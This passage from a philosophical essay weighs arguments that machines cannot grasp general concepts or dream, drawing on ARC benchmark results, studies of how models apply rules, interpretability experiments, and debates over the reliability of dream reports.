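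In the 1992 edition, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoided some of his earlier criticism. He now worried that a network could generalise from the same examples in many ways. To generalise as we do, he thought, it would require needs and desires like ours, and a body that can move and be injured as ours can. The turtle that a neural network classified as a rifle fits this worry quite well.

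Language models make the worry that machines need bodies less convincing as a general rule, because they learn from text by people who have bodies and who write a great deal about what matters to them. Most current models could explain why a horse's allergy might affect a race. People blind from birth also learn from conversation which colours go with which things, though they have bodies and many other experiences to connect this to. It is still plausible that nobody can learn to ride a horse from text alone, but engineers can give machines sensors and limbs, so needing a body would limit only some designs.

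### Minsky and the meaning of "three"

Each of these arguments compares machines with people, who supposedly grasp concepts better. Marvin Minsky (1982), an artificial-intelligence researcher at MIT, replied in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that people are only slightly aware of what goes on in their heads and mostly guess at the rest.

He discusses STUDENT, a program Daniel Bobrow wrote in 1965 to solve algebra problems in English. In one such problem, Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father, and in two years Bill's father will be three times as old as Bill. Their ages add up to 92, which makes Bill eight. STUDENT used a couple of hundred rules of thumb, such as that "is" usually means "equals", and they sometimes produced the right answer. It had no information about what an uncle is or that ages have to do with time.

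It seems obvious that STUDENT didn't understand the problems, but Minsky asks whether our own meanings might also be "clever bags of tricks". For example, we can recognise three things by counting them, or by matching them one to one against a standard set. We can also recognise five things by seeing a group of two and a group of three, or a familiar shape such as a pentagon. Minsky thinks none of these methods is the real meaning of the number. Each helps with the others, and when one fails, we switch to another. He concludes that a machine restricted to a single definition couldn't understand even what a number is, and that neither could a child or a philosopher with the same restriction.

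This is a good reply to anyone who relies on how understanding seems from the inside, but a less complete account of general concepts. Somebody could still ask what makes counting and matching two ways of recognising the same number, and Ross would say that one must grasp the number first. Minsky can answer that we check the methods against each other and correct whichever one went wrong. His account also suggests that STUDENT could not detect absurd answers because few of its tricks were connected.

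### Turing's examination of a sonnet

Turing gave an example of what command of a general concept might look like. In reply to Jefferson's demand for a machine that wrote a sonnet from feeling, he imagined an oral examination like those teachers use to find out whether a pupil has understood something or just learned it "parrot fashion". The witness being examined has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day.

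The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner replies that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr. Pickwick, the cheerful Dickens character, would not mind the comparison. The witness doesn't think the examiner is serious, and explains that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

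The last answer is impressive because Christmas Day does fall in winter in England, so the witness can't simply deny that it is a winter's day. The witness has to see that the phrase usually calls up cold and gloom, that Christmas is an exception, and that the exception doesn't help in a poem meant to flatter someone. "Winter's day" also differs from "triangle" in that some winter days are better examples than others, while all triangles are equally triangles. Using the phrase well requires knowing which days are the better examples.

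A machine that kept doing this when asked new questions would have the concept on the behavioural reading. Turing rightly said that such a machine could hardly be "an easy contrivance", like a recording of someone reading a sonnet. A long examination would also give fairly good evidence of how the machine works, since no stored list could contain answers to every question an examiner might invent.

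But the examiner would have to invent them, because Turing's dialogue has been in print since 1950. A language model trained on it could repeat the remark about Christmas without being able to say anything sensible about a typical Monday. Even the witness in the dialogue was not entirely original, since the first line of the sonnet is Shakespeare's.

Kripke's example shows that no examination could rule out every odd interpretation of the witness's words, but we pass human candidates anyway. We also could not learn from the answers whether the witness felt anything about winter. Searle could give all of them from his room without understanding them. Good answers will not persuade someone who already accepts his argument, so Turing's examination is useful mainly to people who think that what a machine can do with a concept is evidence of whether it has one.

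## What tests of general concepts show about current systems

Researchers now test machines for general concepts by showing a system a few examples of a rule and checking whether it applies the right rule to a case it hasn't seen. They use new cases for much the same reason that Turing's examiner had to invent new questions, which is that a witness could have memorised the answers to old ones. On the behavioural reading, such tests can check the claim that machines cannot grasp general concepts, because a machine without the concept should fail once the new cases differ enough from the examples.

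A test of whether a machine grasps a general concept can mislead if the test case isn't really new to the machine, or if some other rule happens to give the same answer as the concept. Much of the disagreement about the results is over whether either happened.

### Chollet's grid puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the best-known test of this kind, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then has to apply that rule to a new grid, and the answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

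A very small puzzle in this style could use single rows instead of grids:

- blue, yellow, magenta → yellow
- orange, grey, red → grey
- green, maroon, yellow → ?

The answer is maroon, because the rule is to keep the middle colour. Maroon doesn't appear in either example, so remembering the earlier answers doesn't help. The solver needs something like the concept "middle", which applies to any colours in a row of any odd length.

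Real ARC puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on his puzzles. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are useless, and that a handful of examples is too few to learn from by statistics alone. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects and geometry, with no language or outside facts.

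Some people find these puzzles much easier than others do. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. But *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites a larger study in which people averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier public set.

### From 20 per cent to above 90

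The program that won the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles. It searched through combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. The best program in the 2024 contest reached 53.5 per cent with a neural network that was trained further on each puzzle's examples before answering. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent with low reasoning effort and 88 per cent with high effort on a different set of 100 puzzles.

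o3 was one of the first language models to reason at length before answering, and this seems to have made most of the difference. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote in 2026 that language models without such reasoning still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Its puzzles have the same format as those in the original ARC-AGI, but the rules take more steps to work out, and the designers tried to make them hard to find by brute search, as *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains. People need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for the older ones, and each puzzle in the set was solved by at least two members of the public. o3 scored 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

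A critic can reply that by then the puzzles were no longer really new to the models. The ARC Prize Foundation itself believes that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on a very large number of similar puzzles. A model can generate such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. As evidence of such training, the foundation describes a test in which the prompt to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think contained only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model's reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code.

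This is good evidence that Gemini was familiar with ARC, but it doesn't show that the model had memorised the answers, since the scored puzzles were secret. People also get better at puzzles with practice, and we don't usually conclude that they lack concepts. Still, if a model has practised on millions of similar puzzles, a high score is weaker evidence of how it would handle something unfamiliar.

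### Games without instructions

The foundation responded to this problem by releasing ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys and in some games can click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to find out what each action does, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which makes them harder to train for.

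Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve all the games therefore doesn't mean a typical person would.

If a good human player takes *h* actions to finish a level and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more than early ones.

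The best model at the release was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50 per cent after the foundation rescored it in April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. In the replays, the models often identified what an action did in one place but failed to turn it into a general rule. Sometimes they mistook the game for a different one from their training. These results strongly support the claim that language models lack general concepts.

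The scaffold, however, caused part of the trouble. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official scaffold dropped the oldest messages once a conversation grew past 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

Whether this was fair depends on the kind of help the scaffold gives. A scaffold that researchers had designed after studying a few of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0 on another. The researchers presumably deserve much of the credit for the 97.1 per cent. Chollet, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer.

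### What GPT-6 Astra's two scores mean

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold is the same plain setup for every company's model, and the model decides what to write down for its later turns. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, four of which are below.

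| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's 62.7 per cent, scored with the Standard scaffold, is the figure to compare with other companies' models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent with the same scaffold. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports exaggerated the improvement by comparing that 7.8 with the 99.9 per cent Astra scored with the other scaffold.

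The 99.9 per cent figure is better evidence of what Astra can do. With the Provider Adapter, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than at maximum effort with the Standard scaffold. So the gap between the two headline figures comes mostly from what Astra could retain from one turn to the next, and probably not from a difference in the concepts it had. People playing these games remember what they were just thinking without writing it down, which is another reason to use the higher figure when comparing Astra with people.

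Astra also learned the games quickly. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Astra's notes suggest that it worked out rules instead of stumbling on solutions. It invented a shorthand for each game, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step stands for a coloured mechanism.

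These results make it very hard to argue that no language model can find a general rule in an unfamiliar situation. They provide less evidence about concepts without sharp definitions. The games have fixed goals and each action always has the same effect, whereas a concept like "winter's day" has typical and untypical cases. This is part of why ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. We also can't tell from the scores whether OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, and someone who accepts Searle's argument can still say that Astra found the rules without understanding anything.

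### Right answers from the wrong rule

The puzzle about the middle colour has a flaw, which appears if we write it the way language models usually receive ARC puzzles, with a digit for each colour:

- 1, 4, 6 → 4
- 7, 5, 2 → 5
- 3, 9, 4 → ?

A model could decide that the rule is to keep the second-smallest number. This fits both examples, but gives 4 in the last row instead of 9. The digits are only labels for colours, so their order shouldn't matter. If the last row had been 3, 6, 8, both rules would have given 6, and the answer wouldn't have shown which one the model had used.

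Beger and colleagues tested for this by asking models to state their rule along with their answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that isolate simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". When *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced the set, people did much better than every machine tested. Beger and colleagues gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all 480 test grids, covering 16 concepts, and compared their results with those of people from the 2023 study. Team members then sorted the rules by whether they captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or didn't fit the examples.

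The table shows the results for models that read the grids as digits and could run code. The last three columns cover only the correct answers.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

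The human percentages exclude the 19 per cent of rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. o3 got slightly more grids right than people, but about 27 per cent of its right answers came with a rule other than the intended one, compared with about 9 per cent of people's.

One of the real puzzles was much like the one above, and a person described its rule as choosing the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest, and this rule gave the correct answer.

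There are reasons not to overstate the difference. The people saw pictures, so they couldn't have been misled by the digits, and nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts if they were given digits. A stated rule may also differ from whatever produced the answer, although the two matched in over 90 per cent of the cases the team checked. "The second-smallest number" is also itself a general concept. A model that uses it can apply a rule to new cases, but that rule will fail when the colours change.

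When the models received pictures, o3 got only 29.2 per cent of the grids right, but 40.0 per cent of its rules captured the intended idea. It often misread the grid even when it had understood the puzzle. Accuracy alone therefore understated o3's grasp of the concepts when it worked from pictures and overstated it in the other format.

Beger and colleagues later ran a small test on GPT-5.2 in which they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#", which leaves every puzzle logically the same. Averaged over two runs, the model's score fell from 79 to 65 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, probably because the digits were familiar from its training. It still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, so familiarity with the digits explains only part of its score.

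### Defining a concept and using it

Some models can explain a concept well and then misuse it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, which correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said they didn't. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just façades.

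Mancoridis and colleagues start from the exams we give to people. Let *f* be someone's interpretation of a concept, a function that classifies each possible example as valid or invalid, and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a set of questions that no person could answer correctly with the wrong *f*. A few questions can be enough because people misunderstand concepts in only a few typical ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A machine might have stranger misunderstandings, so it could agree with *f*\* on the whole keystone and disagree elsewhere. This resembles the problem of telling plus from quus, except that one can look for the disagreement by asking more questions.

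The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions to be correct. They then asked the models to recognise examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, produce new ones, and edit others. The models failed at producing examples 40 per cent of the time, and at editing them just as often. The reported failure rate for recognising examples is 0.55, but guessing scores 1 on that scale, so the models were wrong about 28 per cent of the time.

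People who can define a concept may not always be able to use it. Plenty of students can recite a definition and then fail the exercise. Definitions are probably the easiest part for a language model, because its training data contain so many. The results are convincing evidence that a good definition from these models was a poor test of whether they could use the concept, but they don't show that the models had no grasp of it. The models are also old by now, and only DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at length before answering. It did no better than the others overall.

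### The same test on models from 2026

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the idea to ARC with five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. For each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model had to solve the puzzle in the usual way and also do five other things with its rule:

1. Write a program that carries it out.
2. Say which of five new pairs of grids follow it.
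3. Make up a new pair that follows it.
4. Repair a pair that breaks it.
5. Work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five of the other tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. The order of the models also changed. Kimi's solution rate was 24 percentage points lower than Claude's, but it passed all five tests about as often. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made, no model passed all five tests on more than 8 per cent.

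Some of this drop is expected simply because a model has to pass several tests instead of one. A model that passed each of five tests 85 per cent of the time, with independent failures, would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore took twenty puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and tested it again. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, while five repeats of a single typical test did so in 20.2 per cent. Asking in different ways therefore finds some extra failures, but most of the failures look like ordinary unreliability, which repeating one test would also have exposed.

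Beger and colleagues also report that models frequently contradict rules they have correctly written as programs. When a model's program was right and another of its answers was wrong, the two agreed only 21 per cent of the time. Low agreement is expected here, because a wrong answer should almost always disagree with a right program. Each test also took place in a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its program and had to work out the rule again. A person might also make a mistake on a puzzle they had solved days earlier, though probably less often.

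We can't say how much less often, because no group of ordinary people took the five tests. Two or three members of the research team tried each new puzzle in the usual way, and the team kept it if at least one of them solved it. The models also mostly ran with low reasoning effort, so they may be able to score well above these figures.

In November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues found the same unreliability with a simpler method in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles about the 16 ConceptARC concepts, and tested each rule on ten grids instead of ConceptARC's three. The best of the eight language models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid for 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23 per cent. A low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacked the rule, because a model that always had the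 right rule but had a one-in-ten chance of getting each grid wrong would solve all ten for only 35 per cent of puzzles. But one correct grid is weak evidence that a model has the rule.

Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy varied widely between concepts. It got 83 per cent of grids right for "center", but only 40 per cent for "order", 36 per cent for "same and different" and 33 per cent for "count". These scores count against both the claim that current models have no general concepts and the claim that they have all the ordinary ones. Qwen3.5-27B is far smaller than the leading commercial models, though, so Astra may not have the same weaknesses.

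Mondorf and colleagues also trained a much smaller network on only these puzzles. With three examples of each rule, it fully solved 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it fully solved 58 per cent, more than any of the language models, which were given only three. It could therefore learn many of these rules, but it needed far more examples than the puzzles normally provide.

### Looking inside the model

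All of this evidence comes from the systems' answers. On the mechanistic reading, a machine has a concept only if something inside it stands for the concept in general, so researchers also have to examine the network.

As a language model reads a puzzle, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. Mondorf and colleagues recorded these numbers in Qwen3.5-27B just after it read the third example, when it should have been able to work out the rule. They tested whether puzzles that need the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produce more similar numbers than puzzles that need different ones. In the layer where the effect was strongest, a puzzle's numbers were closer to those of a puzzle needing the same operation than to those of one needing a different operation 73.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

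To check whether puzzles with the same operation simply looked alike, the researchers compared only puzzles that looked similar. The figure was still 71.6 per cent, whereas a comparison based on visual features alone gave 60 per cent. The network therefore seems to represent something like "move this object" in a partly similar way across quite different puzzles. The network grouped puzzles less clearly by the concepts that ConceptARC's designers had in mind, such as "inside and outside"; the figure in the same layer was 64.5 per cent.

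This doesn't yet show that the model uses the pattern to solve the puzzle. A car's speedometer follows its speed very closely, but pushing the needle with your finger won't make the car go faster. To find out whether a pattern inside a network is more like the needle or more like the accelerator, researchers have to change it and see what happens:

1. Find a pattern of activity that appears when the model deals with a particular idea. Researchers often call this a feature.
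2. Predict how the answer should change if the model relies on that feature.
3. Give the model the same prompt, but strengthen the feature, suppress it or replace it with another while the network is running.
4. Compare the new answer with the prediction, and with the effect of an equally large change to some unrelated feature.

For the grid puzzles, researchers could shift the numbers for a "recolour" puzzle towards those typical of "move" puzzles. If the model then moved the object instead of recolouring it, the pattern would be part of how it chooses the operation. Mondorf and colleagues suggest an experiment of this kind but did not run it, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

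In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that were active for the same idea in English, French and Chinese, for example when the model had to give the opposite of "small". When they replaced the features for "small" with ones for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in the language of the prompt. This is stronger evidence of a general concept than a correct answer alone, because the same internal change had the right effect in three languages that share few words. A separate list of memorised opposites for each language would probably not produce this result.

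A critic can still object that a forced change may push the network into a state it would never reach on its own, so the experiment shows only what the feature can do, not what it normally does. The researchers also chose the label "small" from a limited number of examples, and the feature may represent something slightly different in cases they didn't try. More experiments can answer both objections, but not the arguments of Ross or Searle, which don't depend on what researchers find inside the network.

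## The argument that machines cannot dream

Nobody can check a dream against a right answer, as an examiner can with a program's solution to a grid puzzle. Dreamers mostly lie still, and other people learn about a dream only if the dreamer wakes up, remembers it and describes it. The claim that machines cannot dream is also often unclear, because "dreaming" can mean an experience, a process in the brain, or a function that the process serves.

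### Experience, process and function

In ordinary speech, a dream is an experience. It may seem to a sleeping woman that she is running for a train. Revonsuo (2019), in *Dreaming*, calls dreaming a form of phenomenal consciousness, meaning that it feels like something to dream.

The process of dreaming is whatever the dreamer's brain is doing at the time. Researchers associate dreaming mainly with REM sleep, a stage in which the eyes move rapidly, the muscles go almost completely slack, and the brain's electrical activity looks much like that of someone awake. But REM sleep and dreaming don't always go together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015), people report a dream after about 82 per cent of awakenings from REM sleep and 43 per cent of awakenings from other stages. Domhoff (2005) describes laboratory evidence that at least a tenth of the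 reports from other stages resemble REM reports in form and content.

The function of dreaming is whatever benefit the process provides, which might be strengthening memories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* discusses whether dreaming has an evolutionary function separately from whether dreams are conscious. The process could be useful without any experience, and any experience that accompanies it could be a useless by-product.

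Whether a machine could carry out the process of dreaming or serve its function is an engineering question, and engineers have already built systems whose processing they call dreaming. Building such a system wouldn't refute the claim that a machine cannot experience dreams, which is an argument from consciousness like Jefferson's.

### Gelernter's spectrum

The Yale computer scientist Gelernter (2010), in *Dream-Logic, the Internet and Artificial Thought*, argued that researchers had studied only half of human thought. He observed that our alertness rises and falls during the day. When we are wide awake, we can reason and solve problems. As we tire, our thoughts drift, and each one leads to another that resembles it. When our alertness is lowest, we fall asleep and dream.

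Memory changes as a person moves from alertness toward dreaming. An alert person who remembers the beach last summer inspects the memory from outside, while a dreamer is back on the beach and takes it for reality. Gelernter thinks that shared emotions connect the memories in a dream, even if the events have little else in common. The first warm day of spring might bring back a trip to the movies with a girl because both produced the same nameless feeling. He thinks this is how new analogies form, and that creativity is possible only when thoughts have started to drift.

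Gelernter concluded that "no computer will be able to think like a man unless it can hallucinate". He believed that software could meet this condition outwardly, and suggested building software models of consciousness and memory and moving them up and down the spectrum. The models would need simulated emotions, and therefore a simulated body, which he considered a formidable problem. He expected engineers to solve it, perhaps by training software to imitate one person's emotional responses. The computer would then "ponder, converse and solve problems just as a man would".

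According to a profile in Time, Gelernter and a colleague had tried to write a program with a sort of dial that moved it from strict logic towards hallucination. The program fell short of his hopes, but he still thought computers had more than enough capacity to mimic unfocused thought. Language models now have a setting, called temperature, that makes unlikely words more likely. Turning it up produces looser and eventually incoherent text. It is a crude version of Gelernter's dial because it doesn't link memories by emotion.

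Gelernter says software could never have the experience of dreaming. A man who imagines a rose senses its colour and fragrance, but for a computer that describes the rose equally well, "there is only a blank". He calls such a computer a zombie, the philosophers' term for something that behaves like a person but feels nothing. He says its lack of an inner life would make no practical difference. Testing whether a machine can produce dreamlike stories could therefore neither support nor refute his claim.

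Gelernter's claim that thought requires the whole spectrum is doubtful, at least for dreaming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions findings that some people partly or completely stop dreaming after brain injuries, and we don't conclude that they have stopped thinking. Gelernter could reply that they still daydream and have feelings, but then dreaming itself isn't necessary for thought. He also holds that "intelligence" can only mean human-like intelligence, which makes his requirement partly a matter of definition.

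### French fries and feelings

Gelernter (2015), in *Why Can't "Being" Be Computed?*, stated flatly that computers will never think. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Computers produce only information. They don't produce physical things or changes in physical things.
2. Being happy is a physical state of a person, just as being french fried is a physical state of a potato.
3. Therefore, no computer can produce happiness, or any other feeling.
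4. A mind needs feeling as well as thinking, and dreaming is mostly feeling.
5. Therefore, no computer can have a mind.

The first premise is true of a program considered as a list of instructions, but the dispute is about whether a running computer can dream. A running computer is a physical object whose voltages change in response to what happens around it, so Gelernter needs to show that none of its physical states could be a feeling. In 2010 he tried to show this by comparing consciousness to photosynthesis. No program can make a laptop turn carbon dioxide into sugar, because the laptop is made of the wrong stuff, and he thinks no program can make it conscious for the same reason.

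He may be right, but a simulation of something is sometimes the real thing. Simulated photosynthesis produces no sugar, whereas a simulated game of chess is still a game of chess. People disagree about whether dreaming is more like making sugar or playing chess, and the comparison with french fries assumes an answer.

Gelernter adds that a variant of his argument applies to any machine, but he doesn't give the variant. The comparison with photosynthesis suggests otherwise, since a machine made of the right chemicals might well produce sugar. His argument is at most a reason to think that computers can't dream.

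In a later essay for Inference, Gelernter says consciousness is "non-computable" and compares it to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. His proof doesn't support Gelernter's claim about feelings, because the halting problem is a set of questions with definite answers, and a feeling isn't an answer to a question. Melting isn't computable in Gelernter's sense either, and no theorem is needed to show that.

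### "All a computer does is compute"

A shorter argument appears on Mind Matters, a website that defends human exceptionalism. Mind Matters (2018) called thought the "antithesis of computation", because thoughts are about something, while computation operates without regard to meaning. In its *Tech Hype Watch*, Eric Holloway applied this idea to dreams. He argues that dreaming requires understanding meaning, which computers can't do because they just apply rules to symbols. To argue that better computers won't be able to dream either, he appeals to the Church-Turing thesis, which he states as the claim that everything physical can be reduced to computation.

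The second step is Searle's argument, so anyone who accepts the systems reply will reject it. The first step also needs more support than Holloway gives it. He says that dreams can feel real because of the meaning in our minds, but it isn't obvious that a dream has to mean anything to the dreamer. Many people believe that dogs dream, and they needn't think that dogs understand much.

Holloway's version of the Church-Turing thesis, that everything physical reduces to computation, causes a worse problem because it also applies to the brain. It would follow that either people can't dream or dreaming requires something that isn't physical. Holloway may well accept the second option, but then his argument depends on an immaterial mind, which he would have to argue for separately. The usual version of the thesis is much weaker. It holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that can be computed,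 which has no bearing on whether a physical object that computes might also have experiences.

Without Holloway's additions, the argument is that computers only compute, so they can't dream. This doesn't follow, because one could equally say that brains only pass electrical and chemical signals between cells, and brains dream. The argument needs a further premise that no computation could amount to a dream, which is nearly the conclusion itself. If "dream" means the process or the function of dreaming, the premise is also implausible, because a computer can certainly reprocess stored records while idle.

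Rejecting the argument doesn't show that computers can have dream experiences. Another reason for thinking they can't, which Burnett gave in *Can Machines Dream? (3)*, is that we lack an adequate definition of what the mind does when it dreams. Ronny Siebes of the Free University of Amsterdam replied that this doesn't prove that machines can't dream. Without a definition, we would be in no better position to show that they do.

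### Malcolm's doubt about human dreams

It is hard to prove that people have experiences while they sleep. In 1953 Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman woke sleepers during periods of eye movement, and the sleepers reported detailed dreams after 20 of 27 awakenings. Four years later, William Dement and Kleitman proposed using eye movements to study dreaming objectively.

The philosopher Norman Malcolm attacked this idea in his 1959 book *Dreaming*. *Reporting dream experience* (Windt, 2013) explains that Malcolm took a concept's meaning to be the criteria we use to apply it. For dreaming, he thought the only criterion is that someone wakes up and tells a dream. He also thought that being sound asleep logically excludes being conscious. If a man dreams that he climbed a mountain, it doesn't follow that he climbed one in his sleep, and Malcolm argued that if a man dreams that he was afraid,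 it doesn't follow that he was afraid in his sleep. In his view, scientists who used eye movements as the test of dreaming were no longer talking about the same thing.

Malcolm's critics replied that we don't need a single decisive criterion to believe in dream experiences, as long as they are part of the simplest and most plausible explanation of everything we observe. Thomas Nagel added that Malcolm had at most made an observation about how we use the word "experience", which doesn't imply that nothing goes on in our minds while we dream. Malcolm's argument has the same weakness as Mays's appeal to the dictionary, since we can't learn what happens to sleepers from a definition of sleep.

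### Dennett's cassettes

Daniel Dennett raised a more difficult doubt in *Are Dreams Experiences?* (1976). He suggested that the brain might compose dreams unconsciously and put them into memory at the moment of waking, like a cassette into a player. The sleeper would then seem to remember a dream without having experienced one.

One reason to take this seriously is that some dreams seem to anticipate the noise that ends them. Rosen (2013), in *What I make up when I wake up*, retells a dream in which a man is challenged to a duel in a saloon and hears the fatal shot just as a car backfires outside. If he experienced the story in order, the challenge came before the noise it led up to. A cassette chosen on waking could have an ending that matches the noise. Some of these cases might also be coincidence, or the dream might have changed to include the sudden noise. Blackmore, in *A retroselection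 theory of dreams*, proposes instead that the waking mind selects one of many possible stories from leftover scraps of memory.

Dennett mainly argued that dreamers can't tell which theory is true, because a real memory of a dream and an inserted one would seem exactly alike. Dream reports therefore can't settle the question.

### Signals from sleepers

The best evidence against Dennett comes from lucid dreams, in which people know that they are dreaming. Before going to sleep, the dreamer agrees with researchers on a pattern of eye movements, such as right-left-right-left. The eyes can still move in REM sleep, so a dreamer who becomes lucid can make the signal, and electrodes record it. On waking, the dreamer confirms making it. Some lucid dreamers have also responded to sounds from the experimenters. Others have signalled at the start and end of a task in the dream, and some tasks took slightly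 longer than they do in waking life. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a dream appears all at once on waking.

Rosen finds no plausible explanation of the signals except that the sleeper is conscious. Windt points out that a determined sceptic could still say that the unconscious process that composes the dream might also move the eyes, or that lucid dreaming might be a mixture of sleep and waking that reveals little about ordinary dreams. She argues that if we don't accept dream reports as evidence, no other evidence can rule out the cassette theory. She thinks we should trust reports that researchers collect promptly under good conditions, because real experiences during sleep best explain them.

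This seems right about whether people dream, but it doesn't make every detail of a dream report reliable. Rosen argues that people often invent parts of their dreams when they wake, partly because they forget quickly and try to make sense of what they remember.

### What a language model's dream report is worth

Suppose a chatbot says it dreamed about a flooded library last night. Most chatbots compute only while reading or writing text. If this is one of them and nobody used it last night, it was running no process that could have been a dream, so its report is false. It is harder to say whether a system dreams if it processes stored records while idle.

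Even then, its report would be weak evidence of an experience. Language models learn from novels, diaries and forum posts that are full of dreams, so they can describe one convincingly whether or not they had one. The general rule for weighing a report is:

odds after the report = odds before it × P(report if it dreamed) / P(report if it didn't)

If the system would describe a dream 90 per cent of the time whether or not it had dreamed, its report should not change our minds. People also learn from others how to describe dreams. But their reports vary with the stage of sleep from which researchers wake them, and copying other people's stories wouldn't explain this. Other people also have brains like our own, which gives us some reason to believe they dream even before they tell us so.

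A system's denial that it dreams is just as weak as evidence. If its developers trained it to deny having experiences, it would do so whether or not it had any. A lack of dream reports is also weak evidence, because people forget most of their dreams. In one study that Windt cites, more than a third of the reports from non-REM sleep came from people who felt they had dreamed but couldn't remember what. A machine might likewise keep no record of what it did while idle.

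A better test would look for a connection between the report and the process:

1. Train a system on text from which researchers have removed descriptions of dreams.
2. Let it reprocess stored material at random times while it is idle, and record what it processes.
3. Ask it later what happened, without giving it the record.
4. Change the material and see whether the answers change in the same way.

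If the answers matched the record, the system would have some access to its own idle processing, much as a lucid dreamer's signals show access to a dream. Researchers could also answer Dennett's question about timing more easily than they can for people, by checking whether the system composed the story while idle or only when asked.

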